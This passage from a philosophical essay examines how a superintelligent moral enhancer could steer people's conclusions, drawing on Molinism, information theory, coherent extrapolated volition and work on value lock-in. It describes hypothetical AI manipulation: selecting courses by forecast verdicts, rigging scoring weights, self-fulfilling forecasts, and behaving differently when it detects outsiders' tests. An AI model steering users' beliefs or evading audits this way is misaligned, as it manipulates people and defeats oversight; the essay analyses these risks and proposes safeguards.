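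The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* places middle knowledge between God's knowledge of necessary truths, such as 1 + 1 = 2, and his knowledge of what he himself will bring about. It covers what every possible person would freely do in any circumstances. God doesn't decide these truths, but he decides whom to create and in what circumstances. Molina's modern followers, called Molinists, say that God "strongly" actualises an event when he causes it, and "weakly" actualises it when he puts a person where she will freely bring it about. In these terms, a superintelligence that chose course A because of its forecast would weakly actualise a majority.

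Adams (1991), a critic of Molina's theory, remarks that someone who knew exactly how everyone would respond to every combination of incentives could probably become emperor of the world without being all-powerful.

The power has a limit. Bergmann (2024) points out in *Modest Molinism* that God can bring about only the free acts that people would perform in some circumstances he could put them in. Similarly, if no honest course would lead most of the city to accept a claim, the superintelligence couldn't get a majority for it by choosing among honest courses.

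Thomas Flint, a leading modern defender of Molinism, says that "our actions remain genuinely free, not the robotic effects of divine causal determination", because God does not decide what people would do. But in the same passage, which the blog post *The New Defenders of Molinism* quotes at length, Flint says that God has "great control" over people's actions, in the sense that he intends or permits every one of them. So Flint accepts that selection by foresight is a form of control, but denies that it makes people unfree.

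William Hasker (1998) rejects middle knowledge. In *The Openness of God*, he describes a God who cannot plan his dealings with people around how they will respond, and so is not a manipulator "pressing the right buttons". This God governs mainly through general strategies that are good as a whole, without foreseeing or intending their detailed results when he adopts them. He takes risks, and people can disappoint him. Hasker's God is a lot like Schaefer's enhancer, who chooses reliable methods and accepts whatever people conclude.

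Hasker's criticism has become a standard objection to Molinism. As Bergmann states it, God manipulates people by putting them in circumstances where he knows they will do as he chooses, and people whom God manipulates in this way do not act freely. Dean Zimmerman, who has developed a stronger version, is tempted to say that being free simply means not being under someone else's complete control, but he admits he can't prove it. Bergmann replies that people keep the power to act otherwise. Someone who freely does what God foresaw could still have refrained, and then what God knew about that person would have been different.

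Bergmann also defends this kind of control as benign. He says the word "manipulation" suggests bad motives, which a perfectly good God wouldn't have. He also says a creator may control his creatures in ways that would be inappropriate between people, though he grants that even well-meaning parents can control their children too much. Neither defence justifies such control by a superintelligence, which did not create the people it teaches and may not be perfectly good.

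Hasker's God still knows a great deal about how likely people are to make each choice, so Bergmann thinks he could exercise a much stronger version of the control that parents have over children, or con artists over their victims. A superintelligence would presumably also deal in probabilities. It might have little idea what Nora would conclude from course A and still be nearly certain how the city as a whole would divide. If each of a million people independently had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, the share who agreed would almost always fall within about a tenth of a percentage point of 70. The actual margin would be wider, because real people influence one another and the forecast could be mistaken, but an enhancer doesn't need to foresee any one person's decision to choose what most people conclude.

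### When foresight explains what happens

Climenhaga and Rubio (2021), in *Molinism*, explain more exactly how foresight could threaten freedom. Their example is Eve, whom a serpent tempts in Genesis, though God could have had a toad tempt her instead. According to Molinism, God knows that Eve would sin if a serpent tempted her, and this knowledge helps him decide whether to put her in that situation. On this view, the truth about what Eve would do and God's decision to create her in those circumstances both come before her sin in the chain of influence, and together they guarantee it. They argue that some set of prior facts therefore fully explains Eve's sin and everything she does that influences it, so she does not sin freely.

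If instead the only reason God knows that Eve will sin is that she will, then his knowledge played no part in setting up the situation. Climenhaga and Rubio conclude that foreknowledge threatens freedom only if it helps to explain the foreknown event.

Their argument against Molinism assumes that an act is unfree if prior facts fully explain both the act and everything the person does that influences it. Many philosophers reject that assumption, and the argument wouldn't apply directly to a forecast that is only probable. But it suggests asking whether the superintelligence's forecast helped to explain which course it gave people, and we can ask that without settling what freedom is. If it did, the superintelligence controlled the result in much the way Flint's God does, even if each person on the course reasoned freely.

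The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to middle knowledge. Some critics say that people can be free only if God takes a risk on what they will do, and Molinists reply that this assumes what the critics need to prove. If what matters is whether the forecast affects the enhancer's choice, the enhancer can know the result and doesn't have to take that risk. A superintelligence might know exactly where each course leads and still choose without using that knowledge.

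### Foreseeing without intending

The most familiar defence is that foreseeing a result is different from intending it. A doctor who prescribes a strong painkiller to relieve pain may foresee that it will make the patient drowsy without intending it. Schaefer's definitions support this defence because they depend on what the enhancer designs the intervention to do. If course A scored 85 and the others 75, a superintelligence could choose A for its score and accept the 70 per cent as a side effect.

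The defence is weaker when the courses score equally, because something else has to settle the choice. If the superintelligence chooses A because of A's forecast, it intends the result. Even if it has no wish for a majority, it might refuse any course with a forecast below 50 per cent. It wouldn't be aiming at 70 per cent, but the forecasts would still explain why the city got A or B rather than C. Outsiders also can't easily tell what a superintelligence intends, so people would need a test of how it chooses.

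### Outcome-blind choice

An outcome-blind choice is one in which the conclusions that the enhancer forecasts have no effect on which intervention it chooses. Let *C* be the course it chooses, *S* the process scores of all the courses on offer, and *V* the forecast verdicts. The choice is outcome-blind if, for every course *c*,

P(*C* = *c* | *S*, *V*) = P(*C* = *c* | *S*).

In other words, once you know the scores, the forecasts don't help you predict what the enhancer will choose. We can test this for a single choice by keeping the scores fixed, moving the forecasts from one course to another, and asking whether the enhancer would choose differently. In the table, all three courses score 75.

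| Rule for choosing | Forecasts: A 70%, B 50%, C 30% | Forecasts: A 30%, B 70%, C 50% | Outcome-blind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest forecast | A | B | No |
| Forecast nearest to 50% | B | C | No |
| First in the alphabet | A | A | Yes |
| Equal lottery | One chance in three each | One chance in three each | Yes |

An enhancer who follows the second rule has decided how divided people ought to be, though the rule may seem fair because it leaves the city evenly divided. That might be harmless if the question is what we owe to strangers, but hardly anyone would want the enhancer to choose a course because it left half the population in favour of slavery.

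Information theory gives a way to measure how much an enhancer could settle if its choice were not outcome-blind. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose eight courses have equal scores, and each leads to a different combination of majorities for or against three contested claims, about duties to strangers, eating meat and assisted dying. By choosing one course, the enhancer settles all three majorities. That is 3 bits of steering, the most that a single choice among eight options can provide (log₂ 8 = 3), whereas an outcome-blind choice provides none.

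If the superintelligence made a similar choice in each of ten school years, it would have up to 30 bits, enough to select one of more than a billion combinations of results. If it taught each pupil separately, it would have up to 30 bits for every pupil. These are upper limits, because some courses will lead to the same conclusions. The number of bits doesn't measure how much a question matters, so one bit might settle a trivial dispute or the fate of a persecuted minority.

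Equally scored options would probably be easy to find. Zimmerman objects that Molinism allows God to control people's free choices through things that seem irrelevant, such as the pattern of specks of dust before the Big Bang. Bergmann answers that a circumstance is relevant to someone's choice only if it is part of her mental state or can affect it. Dust from before the Big Bang doesn't meet this condition, but small details of a course easily do. The order of the exercises or the name of the person in an example might affect what students conclude without affecting how well they reason. A superintelligence could write 1,024 versions of one course that differ only in such details, and choosing among them would give it up to 10 bits of control over students' conclusions.

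### Scores that someone set by looking at verdicts

Choosing a course without looking at the conclusions people are forecast to reach fails if those forecasts have already influenced the scores. Suppose the process measure averages two tests, one of spotting contradictions and one of understanding other people's perspectives. With equal weights, the three courses tie.

| Course | Contradictions | Perspectives | Score with equal weights | Score with 60% on perspectives | Forecast agreement |
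|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 75 | 78 | 70% |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| C | 90 | 60 | 75 | 72 | 30% |

An enhancer who wanted a majority could look at the forecasts, put 60 per cent of the weight on perspectives, and then always choose the option with the highest score. Given the scores, its choice of A would be outcome-blind, because it would choose A however the forecasts changed. But the forecasts would already have influenced the choice when the enhancer set the weights. In a diagram like Climenhaga and Rubio's, the arrows would run from forecasts to weights to scores to choice, so a test that holds the scores fixed would miss this influence.

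The enhancer therefore needs a second rule. It must fix the measure and the list of courses before making any forecasts, or have people who haven't seen the forecasts fix them. Equal weights would then count as fair because of how they were chosen, even though a half isn't especially neutral. This rule doesn't remove every moral assumption from the measure, since any test of reasoning may favour some outlooks, as the Defining Issues Test may favour people who question authority. But nobody would have chosen the test because of the outlooks it favours.

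A superintelligence may find it hard to follow the rule. A human examiner can avoid reading a file, but a system that understands people very well might see where a course leads as soon as it reads the syllabus. It would then have to ignore what it knows, like a juror told to disregard something she has heard. It would be safer for the superintelligence to submit many courses and for a much simpler system, which can score them but can't forecast people's conclusions, to choose among them. But the superintelligence could still submit only courses that lead where it wants.

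Outsiders could also give the superintelligence false forecasts of people's conclusions and see whether its choices change, to test whether it really ignores such forecasts. This should catch a careless enhancer, but a system that could forecast a city's opinions might well recognise a false forecast and behave differently when it thought someone was testing it.

Outcome-blind choice can also be morally objectionable. Suppose the superintelligence foresees that one of the courses will, for some odd reason, lead 90 per cent of people to favour persecuting a minority. It would have to ignore this. A human enhancer can rely, as Schaefer does in his thesis, on the general tendency of good reasoning to lead to good outcomes, because she doesn't know which cases are the exceptions. A superintelligence might know, and people in the minority would have good reason to object if it went ahead with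 that course.

### Drawing lots, with a few vetoes

A lottery among equally scored courses is the simplest outcome-blind rule. If someone else runs the draw, nobody has to trust the superintelligence's intentions. With courses A, B and C, the expected share of people who agree with the claim is 50 per cent, whatever the superintelligence prefers.

A lottery works only if the enhancer has to accept the result. Suppose it wants as many people as possible to agree and may reject the first draw. It will keep A, and it loses nothing by keeping B, but if it draws C it will draw again from all three courses. The expected share rises from 50 per cent to (70 + 50 + 50)/3, or about 57 per cent. With two chances to redraw, it rises to about 61 per cent. The enhancer could also change which courses are in the draw. Adding a fourth with a forecast of 70 per cent would raise the expected share from 50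 to 55 per cent, even without a redraw.

Assigning courses by lottery also gives people no more say over which one they take. Climenhaga and Rubio discuss Garcia, whose decisions depend on a tiny ball bouncing round a roulette wheel in his head. They think he acts freely only if the ball's landing counts as something he does. A city-wide lottery isn't something the citizens do, unless they voted for it. The citizens still reason for themselves on the course they get, so they are much better off than Garcia would be if the ball simply happened to him. But if small differences between courses largely decide what people conclude, a lottery replaces the enhancer's preference with luck.

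A limited veto might reduce the moral drawbacks of outcome-blind choice. Suppose a committee can look at the forecasts for eight equally scored courses and remove one before the draw. If the committee is equally likely to object to each course, the veto gives it log₂ 8 − log₂ 7, or about 0.19, bits of steering, compared with 3 for a free choice. Being able to remove four courses would give it 1 bit, and being able to remove seven would give it all 3.

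A small exception for atrocious results needn't bring back most of the enhancer's control. The committee would still have to judge which result was morally worst, and in a slave-owning society it might, like the enhancer in Schaefer's example, remove the course that produced abolitionists. But with only one veto, it could still get a course that produced abolitionists if several of the other seven did so.

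### Letting people choose their own programme

Schaefer allows people to change their own inclinations because doing so doesn't replace their will with someone else's. Two cases that Climenhaga and Rubio adapt from Derk Pereboom support this. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes a man called Plum reason so selfishly that he decides to kill White. He doesn't seem to act freely. In the second, Plum already wants White dead but fears he will lose his nerve, so he anonymously pays the neuroscientists to press the button. Now he does seem responsible, because his bribe helps explain the killing and nothing else fully explains the bribe. If Nora chooses course A for herself, her choice likewise helps explain what she later thinks.

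But someone has to decide which courses to offer and how to present them. Suppose 60 per cent of people take whichever course appears first and 20 per cent take each of the others, and that people's conclusions depend only on the course they take. With A first, 58 per cent of the city will end up agreeing with the claim. With C first and A last, 42 per cent will. The superintelligence could therefore shift the result by 16 points without denying anyone a free choice. That is less than the 40 points it controls when it assigns courses itself, but still a lot. It could reduce this influence by giving each person the courses in a random order.

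The superintelligence must also decide whether to tell people where the courses lead. Nora can't make an informed choice if she knows only the titles. But if she knows the forecasts, she may choose the course most likely to confirm what she already believes, and learn little about whether she is right. Schaefer would probably allow this, since Nora is following her own considered judgement. That standard protects people from the enhancer's influence, but not from the influence of their upbringing, as in Huck Finn's case.

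### Raising people only to a threshold

The superintelligence could also stop once everyone reasons well enough, for instance well enough to take a full part in society, as Rawls would have a state do when it educates children. This helps because it limits how many choices the superintelligence makes. If it chose among eight options for each course, and two courses were enough where it might otherwise have given ten, the most it could gain from its choices would fall from 30 bits to 6.

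But a threshold can give the enhancer more freedom in each choice. Suppose eight courses score 91, 88, 84, 82, 79, 76, 74 and 71. If the superintelligence has to use the course with the highest score, it has no choice. If it may use any course that scores at least 70, all eight qualify, so it again has up to 3 bits of choice. A threshold therefore needs a further rule, such as a lottery among the courses that pass or a requirement to use the shortest one. Someone must also set the threshold before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise, an enhancer might raise it from 70 to 75 to exclude the last two courses because of the verdicts they are forecast to produce.

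### Disclosure and the chance to go back

Teng and colleagues' chatbot could steer people partly because its instructions were hidden. A superintelligence could publish its forecasts, its scoring rules and the courses it rejected. Citizens could then see that choosing A over C would affect 400,000 people's opinions, and demand a lottery or a vote. Disclosure therefore seems worth having whatever other restraints the superintelligence accepts. But it doesn't stop the superintelligence from choosing A because of the verdicts people would reach, and a public that already likes those verdicts may not complain.

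Publishing a forecast can also change what people think. Suppose people in the city tend to adopt whatever view they expect most others to hold. The superintelligence could then announce that 70 per cent will agree with the claim, or that 30 per cent will, and either forecast would come true. It could therefore steer people by choosing which accurate forecast to publish. Real opinions are seldom this easy to move, but a system that could foresee the effects of its courses could presumably foresee the effects of its announcements too. To avoid steering people this way, it could publish forecasts for all the courses before the draw and have someone else choose the wording.

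Being able to reverse a programme would help people who regretted it. If someone concluded that course A had misled her, she could take course C, or undo whatever a drug had changed. This makes mistakes less harmful, especially with interventions on the brain.

If people could later ask to have the programme's effects reversed, they would make that decision using the views it had given them. Few people who came to think that we owe strangers as much as neighbours would regret having learned it, and the same may be true of people who learned the opposite. A superintelligence could choose the programme whose participants would be least likely to ask for a reversal. The number of requests would then depend on how well it had predicted people, and would be very weak evidence of whether the programme had been good for them.

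People could partly avoid this by setting the terms of a review before the course began. They could fix a date, decide what evidence would count against the course, and give some of the votes to people who hadn't taken it. Those people would judge the course from the outlook they already had. That outlook may be no better, but the superintelligence wouldn't have chosen it unless it had also been choosing what else they learned.

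## What each approach does to moral diversity and to value lock-in

Giving votes to people who haven't taken a course is a safeguard only while some of them see things differently from those who have. If every good course led people to the same outlook, critical outsiders would be hard to find, and it would matter a great deal whether that outlook was right. The safeguard therefore depends partly on whether people with better capacities would come to agree.

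### Would better judges agree?

If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and if logic, knowledge and empathetic understanding help people find them, then people who improve these capacities should move towards the same views wherever they start, just as better instruments and arguments settled whether the Earth moves. Even if there are no moral facts, better capacities should shrink the many moral disputes that are partly about ordinary facts, such as whether a punishment deters crime. Agreement might then go further still, because humans share an evolved psychology and may find much the same things appealing on reflection.

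In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reject the idea that rational people would end up with one ethics if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. They call this idea the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They point out that people go on disagreeing after more education and more time to think. For example, Christians believe that each person has a soul and Buddhists deny it. Some cultures think a fair share is an equal one, while others go by need, effort or rank.

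This is good evidence that ordinary education doesn't produce agreement, but ordinary education is far from ideal conditions. Someone who expects convergence can always say that nobody has reflected for long enough. That reply makes the belief in convergence almost impossible to check, and so a poor basis for designing anything. Leibo's group also doubts that societies would converge on factual questions, because they have different norms about what counts as evidence. This is harder to accept, because a society that wrongly judges a bridge safe will discover its mistake when the bridge falls, whereas no comparable event exposes a mistaken view about fairness.

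What agreement or disagreement would mean depends on whether there are independent moral facts.

| | Improved people agree | Improved people still differ |
|---|---|---|
| **There are independent moral facts** | They may have found the truth, or they may share a mistake | Some of them are mistaken, and better capacities haven't revealed it |
| **There are no such facts** | They share a psychology, or had the same training | Nobody need be mistaken, and the differences may last |

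Even someone who is sure there are moral facts should care how people came to agree. Suppose a moral question has two possible answers, equally likely to be right, and any good course has a 70 per cent chance of leading its students to the right one. Ten groups take ten different courses whose errors are independent, and all ten reach the same answer. The odds that they are right are (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to one. If all ten groups take the same course and agree, the odds are still only 7 to 3, because the other nine groups add no evidence. Real courses would share many of their errors, so using ten would help less, but a believer in moral truth still has grounds to want people to reason in several different ways.

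### What people would want if they knew more

An AI system could also leave people as they are and work out what improved versions of them would want. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the first goal to give a superintelligence. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want Fred's volition.

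Extending this to all of humanity takes a much longer definition, and some of its clauses name capacities while others bring in values.

| Clause | Yudkowsky's illustration | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was | A capacity: knowledge |
| "thought faster" | Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate set of ropes would find a simpler way after another week's thought | A capacity: reasoning |
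| "were more the people we wished we were" | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it | Content, which each person's own ideals supply |
| "had grown up farther together" | The AI predicts how people would influence one another, including the social forces that make them nicer | A process, but one that favours niceness |

The first two clauses are close to what Schaefer and Savulescu would improve. The third resembles Schaefer's policy of letting people adjust their own inclinations. The content comes from the person, not the designer, so someone who wished he were more ruthless would presumably become more ruthless in the calculation. The fourth clause is partly a process, since it involves talking with other people, but a designer who includes social influences because they make people nicer has decided that niceness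 is an improvement.

The AI would then act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. This isn't a majority vote, since a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent. In the essay's first version of the rules, blocking an outcome is also easier than steering towards one. If our distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand, the AI shouldn't push cheesecake on us, though it might stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. These rules seem cautious and fair, but they govern how much each person's wishes should count, which is one of the main subjects of political morality.

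Leibo and colleagues treat coherent extrapolated volition as a leading example of the axiom they reject. This is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single unifying moral theory for everyone to find. He wants the AI to leave people's options open where their future choices are unpredictable, and he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate. Leibo and colleagues also object that the procedure gives an imagined, idealized humanity authority over the people who actually exist, and treats their disagreements as noise. That objection is accurate, although Yudkowsky expects people to take over by direct vote once they are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

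Until then, the procedure doesn't improve anyone's moral capacities, just as a directive adviser would leave Nora no better at thinking about charity. The AI might act on excellent judgements that the public couldn't have reached or even followed.

Yudkowsky defends the procedure's fairness with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and fear making a mistake. He asks what advice he would give them, and what advice they would give an atheist in his position. Neither side could usefully tell the other to adopt its creed. He thinks both would recommend extrapolating everyone's volition, partly because the programmers would expect humanity to come round to Islam on reflection and he would not. This is a good argument for choosing a procedure before anyone knows the result, just as an enhancer should fix its measures before making forecasts. It also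 suggests that the agreement would be fragile, because once a superintelligence announced where the procedure led, at least one side would have a reason to withdraw.

### Choosing how to idealise

The philosopher David Enoch, in "Why Idealize?" (2005), asks why anyone's improved self should have authority over what is valuable. It makes sense to trust someone who has a good watch and can see it clearly to tell you the time, because the time doesn't depend on what she thinks and those conditions make her more likely to get it right. A subjectivist, who holds that things are valuable because of people's attitudes to them, can't give this reason, because there is no independent answer for the improved self to get right. The choice of improvements then looks arbitrary, or like a way to avoid embarrassing results.

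A subjectivist can answer that Fred already wants the diamond, and that knowing where it is only helps him get it. This answer works for mistakes about means, but it doesn't cover someone whose values conflict or would change as she learned more.

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) gives cases of this harder sort. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or bad logic, and a committed altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her ideal self has read everything, that self is an egoist. She could say the book would corrupt her or that it would show her something she is missing, and after reading it she would certainly say the second. Full information therefore doesn't settle which self is ideal, and it may not even leave a recognisable person. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy,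 whose favourite world, for reasons no human could understand, consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He wonders whether this creature has seen something precious or has simply become an alien.

Carlsmith sees problems with letting each person's present attitudes choose the procedure for reflection, because people are often as confused about how to reflect as they are about what to value, and some would choose a procedure that shut out information they disliked. Letting the improved self choose is also a problem, because almost any process can produce someone who approves of it. Someone brainwashed into fanaticism might well describe the experience as seeing the light. And if ten copies of someone checked each step of her reasoning for a thousand years, one could always ask why not a hundred copies. He concludes that people can't forever aim to match the self they would become under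 ideal conditions, and have to take part in creating themselves now.

He allows that many procedures might still give similar results, and that few of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. That is fair, and it may be enough for questions about cruelty, but it is less reassuring on the questions that divide thoughtful people now, where small differences in the procedure could matter most. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a vast grid of simulated cells would eventually go blank. The same person would start reflecting with different wishes depending on which of these lives they had grown up in, and "growing up farther together" might mean very different things depending on whom they grew up with.

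The order in which someone's moral capacities are improved can matter as much as which ones are improved. Nora believes that distance is morally irrelevant, but only local appeals move her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this principle has a strength of 5 and her attachment to her town a strength of 6. A logic course would make her give up whichever is weaker, and perspective training, with exercises about people abroad, would lower the attachment to 4. She would give up the principle if she took the logic course first, but the attachment if she took the training first.

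| Order | After the first course | After the second course |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, then perspective | She drops the principle, 5 against 6 | She is less attached to her town, but still thinks that nearness matters |
| Perspective, then logic | Her attachment falls to 4 | She keeps the principle, 5 against 4, and concludes that nearness doesn't matter |

A student who takes the same two courses in a different order can end with opposite views, even if each course does what it is supposed to do. The six capacities on Schaefer and Savulescu's list could be taught in 720 different orders. If each order led to a different outlook, an enhancer who chose the order would have about 9.5 bits of control (log₂ 720) over the result. This is an upper limit, because many orders would lead to the same outlook, but it shows how much an enhancer might decide without teaching any moral conclusions.

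### What becomes of pluralism

If people with improved moral capacities came to agree, moral diversity would shrink even though nobody had implanted their beliefs. Whether that is a loss depends on why diversity is worth having. People who value it as a sign of free thought have no reason to object, provided that the agreement came from thinking. Mill's followers have some reason to object, because dissenters help to expose mistakes, but a population that reasons well should be better at noticing its mistakes than one with implanted beliefs. Only people who value variety for its own sake would regret every case of convergence, and they would have to explain why it is good that some people still defend slavery.

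The loss would also be smaller than it first sounds, because two people can agree about every duty and still live very differently, one as a nurse in a crowded city and the other as a monk. Rival answers to moral questions would disappear. That might still be sad if one of those answers had held a tradition together for centuries, and the tradition's last followers might feel the loss keenly even while they agreed that the answer was wrong.

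Instilling a moral conclusion reduces diversity more when the conclusion is more contested. Removing racial aversion would eliminate very little that a reasonable person would want to keep. Making everyone believe they have a duty to give to charity would end an ongoing disagreement, whether or not the belief was true.

If people diverge, the enhancer's choices about order and emphasis determine which view each person reaches. Giving everyone the same sequence would then produce uniformity by accident. One remedy is to randomize the order for each person. In Nora's city, people like her would divide about evenly between the two views, and neither side could say that its training had been the proper one. Graduates could also compare their results, and one who learned that she would have reached the opposite view by taking her courses in reverse would have a good reason to hold her own view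 less firmly.

Another remedy is to let communities choose. Leibo and colleagues take their picture from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a large quilt of many colours. They think that societies stay together through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise, which let people with incompatible values live side by side, and that shared values do much less of the work. For AI systems, they recommend four principles:

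- **Contextual grounding.** A system should know where it is and whom it is talking to.
- **Community customisation.** Communities should shape the norms of the systems they use, within wider social limits.
- **Continual adaptation.** Systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- **Polycentric governance.** Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority, with no single centre.

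This would protect diversity between communities better than any universal syllabus, but it would do less for people who disagree with their own community. Huck Finn's Missouri was a patch of the American quilt, and an AI system that followed its norms would have helped to return Jim to his owner. The wider limits wouldn't have saved him, since federal law also required the return of runaways. Leibo's group can reply that abolitionists in other patches went on attacking those laws, and that a system with one moral authority might have silenced them. That is a serious reply, though people like Jim would have had to wait. Coercion or habit can also keep a society stable, as the group grant, so stability is not a sign that the arrangement is a good one.

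Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, propose AI systems that not only avoid harm but also help people flourish according to their own conceptions of a good life. They adopt the same four principles (Krier worked on both papers). To avoid paternalism, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. They think people should be free to choose between a system that simply follows instructions and one that supports their long-term development.

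The proposal takes the content from the users, so it could support many conceptions of the good at once. But it still has some content of its own. The research that Laukkonen and colleagues draw on measures flourishing by health, life satisfaction, meaning, good character and close relationships, and a hermit who fasts for most of the year would score badly on several of these. Users' consent can also become outdated. A woman of eighteen might authorise a system to keep her faithful to her church and find at thirty that it still steers her away from doubts she now wants to explore. The group describe good patterns of behaviour as "attractors", stable states towards which a system tends to return. Having several attractors would preserve differences between people, but each might make it harder for one person to change. A simple safeguard would be to make consent expire, so that users have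 to renew it.

### How a verdict could become permanent

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that anyone who had to choose one moral theory permanently would probably regret it, because philosophers keep finding intolerable consequences in every theory. They imagine an all-powerful genie that gives you fifty years to supply a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that obeys orders to the letter. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it will fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasant experience. If you supply nothing, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

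The genie is an extreme case because it has unlimited power and no common sense, whereas a superintelligence might understand perfectly well what people meant. The case against a permanent verdict would still hold, because even a wise interpretation of a mistaken theory would be mistaken, and nobody could change it.

Muehlhauser and Helm note that a machine told to satisfy human desires might change those desires if that were easier than building a world that satisfies them. They quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warns against an AI that fulfils our values "by changing our values". This would be direct moral enhancement applied to everyone, and people would afterwards sincerely say they were satisfied.

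Earlier tyrannies didn't last, because rulers die, successors change their minds and records get lost. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. They think it would become technically possible to store a detailed statement of almost any values and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Digital records can last because machines can compare copies and repair them. If a stored instruction has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a given year, keeping three independent copies and restoring whatever version at least two of them share cuts the chance of a lasting error to about 3 in 10,000 a year. With enough copies, the chance can be made as small as anyone likes. Unlike a dictator's heirs, copies of an AI system could also keep interpreting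 the instruction as the original did.

This argument concerns only what is possible, not whether anyone will do it. It would take an institution strong enough to resist every rival, probably one that most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set up. Schaefer could treat most moral errors as tolerable because later generations would correct them, but an institution of this kind might prevent them from doing so, and a mistake could then do more harm.

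Values could also settle without anyone deciding to fix them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues describe a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people's writing, repeat those beliefs to users, and then learn from what the users write next. In their mathematical model, people and an AI system estimate the same unknown quantity and treat each other's opinions as evidence, even though some of what they receive is their own earlier opinion. If they trust each other enough, the group can become confident in a false answer.

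A simpler calculation shows how quickly such a loop could reduce diversity. Suppose that a model always gives the average opinion of its users, that each user moves a tenth of the way towards it in every round, and that nobody learns anything new. After ten rounds the spread of opinion has fallen to 35 per cent of its original size, and after twenty to 12 per cent. The average never moves, so if it was wrong at the start it is still wrong, but people disagree with it much less.

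Qiu, He and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with language models and in records of real conversations with GPT models. In the conversation records, they found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions were released. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version also changes who uses a chatbot and what they use it for, and what people type can become less varied without their values doing so. The simulations show that the loop could happen, and the usage data are a reason to keep looking. If the loop is real, it is a particular worry for advisers that apply each user's own values, because designers tend to think of these advisers as the most respectful kind.

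### How a method could become permanent

Improving only people's capacities can also cause lock-in, because a method of reflection can be as hard to dislodge as a verdict. In a village where young people defer to the elders, anyone who wonders whether to keep deferring will ask the elders, who will probably say yes. In a town where schools teach everyone to follow the best argument, people who question that method will look for the best argument about it, and they will find the arguments in its favor fairly good. Each method leads people to endorse it, which, as Carlsmith's example of brainwashing suggests, is weak evidence that the method is right.

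Yudkowsky worried that a superintelligence that gave each person their own extrapolated wish would permanently lock in any mistakes in its designers' rules, even though it sounds more pluralist than a collective procedure. The designers would have to decide who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another, and nobody's separate wish could later change those rules. For example, a six-month-old baby's own wishes may not include growing into an adult, so an AI that served only those wishes might turn the baby into something else. He argues that a collective procedure could later hand everything over to individuals, whereas an individual procedure could never switch to a collective one.

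Yudkowsky therefore wants the first procedure to be able to rewrite itself. If people's extrapolated wishes are against being governed by extrapolated wishes, the system should replace itself or shut down. This is an advantage over a fixed list of principles. Yet the procedure would judge any replacement by its own standards, and Yudkowsky admits that different satisfactory starting points might settle into different final procedures, each the best by its own criterion. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a blog post, he says that the builders should have the AI combine the "possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" rather than impress their own values on it. (A reflective equilibrium is a state in which someone has adjusted her principles and her judgements until they fit together.) That keeps the builders' opinions about abortion out of the design, but not their opinions about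 which ways of reflecting count. He acknowledges this in the earlier essay: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

One protection would be to have a person inspect the final result and approve or reject it before the system starts. Yudkowsky calls this person the Last Judge. He is unsure whether it is a good idea, because progress tends to horrify people who haven't lived through it. Someone from the America of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have vetoed it, and even most abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from marriages between Black and white people. A judge from the present would have present prejudices, and a veto would preserve them. Without a judge, though, nobody could stop a procedure that had gone badly wrong.

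Keeping several methods in use would help more than inspecting the results of one. If some communities relied on argument and others on tradition, prayer or long apprenticeship, each would have neighbours who could see faults that its own method missed. The calculation about ten courses gives a reason to want this even if one method is clearly the best, since the others are a check on it. The drawback is that some people will reflect badly. Anyone who thinks argument is the most reliable method has to accept that drawback to be able to find out if she is wrong.

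### Shielding deliberation instead of shaping it

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggests a job for AI that involves neither improving people nor telling them what to think. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want, learn from one another and settle disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, winning elections and fighting wars. Competition also changes people. It favours the beliefs that spread fastest and the kinds of people who win, and he fears that AI will speed this up until humanity has values that nobody would have chosen.

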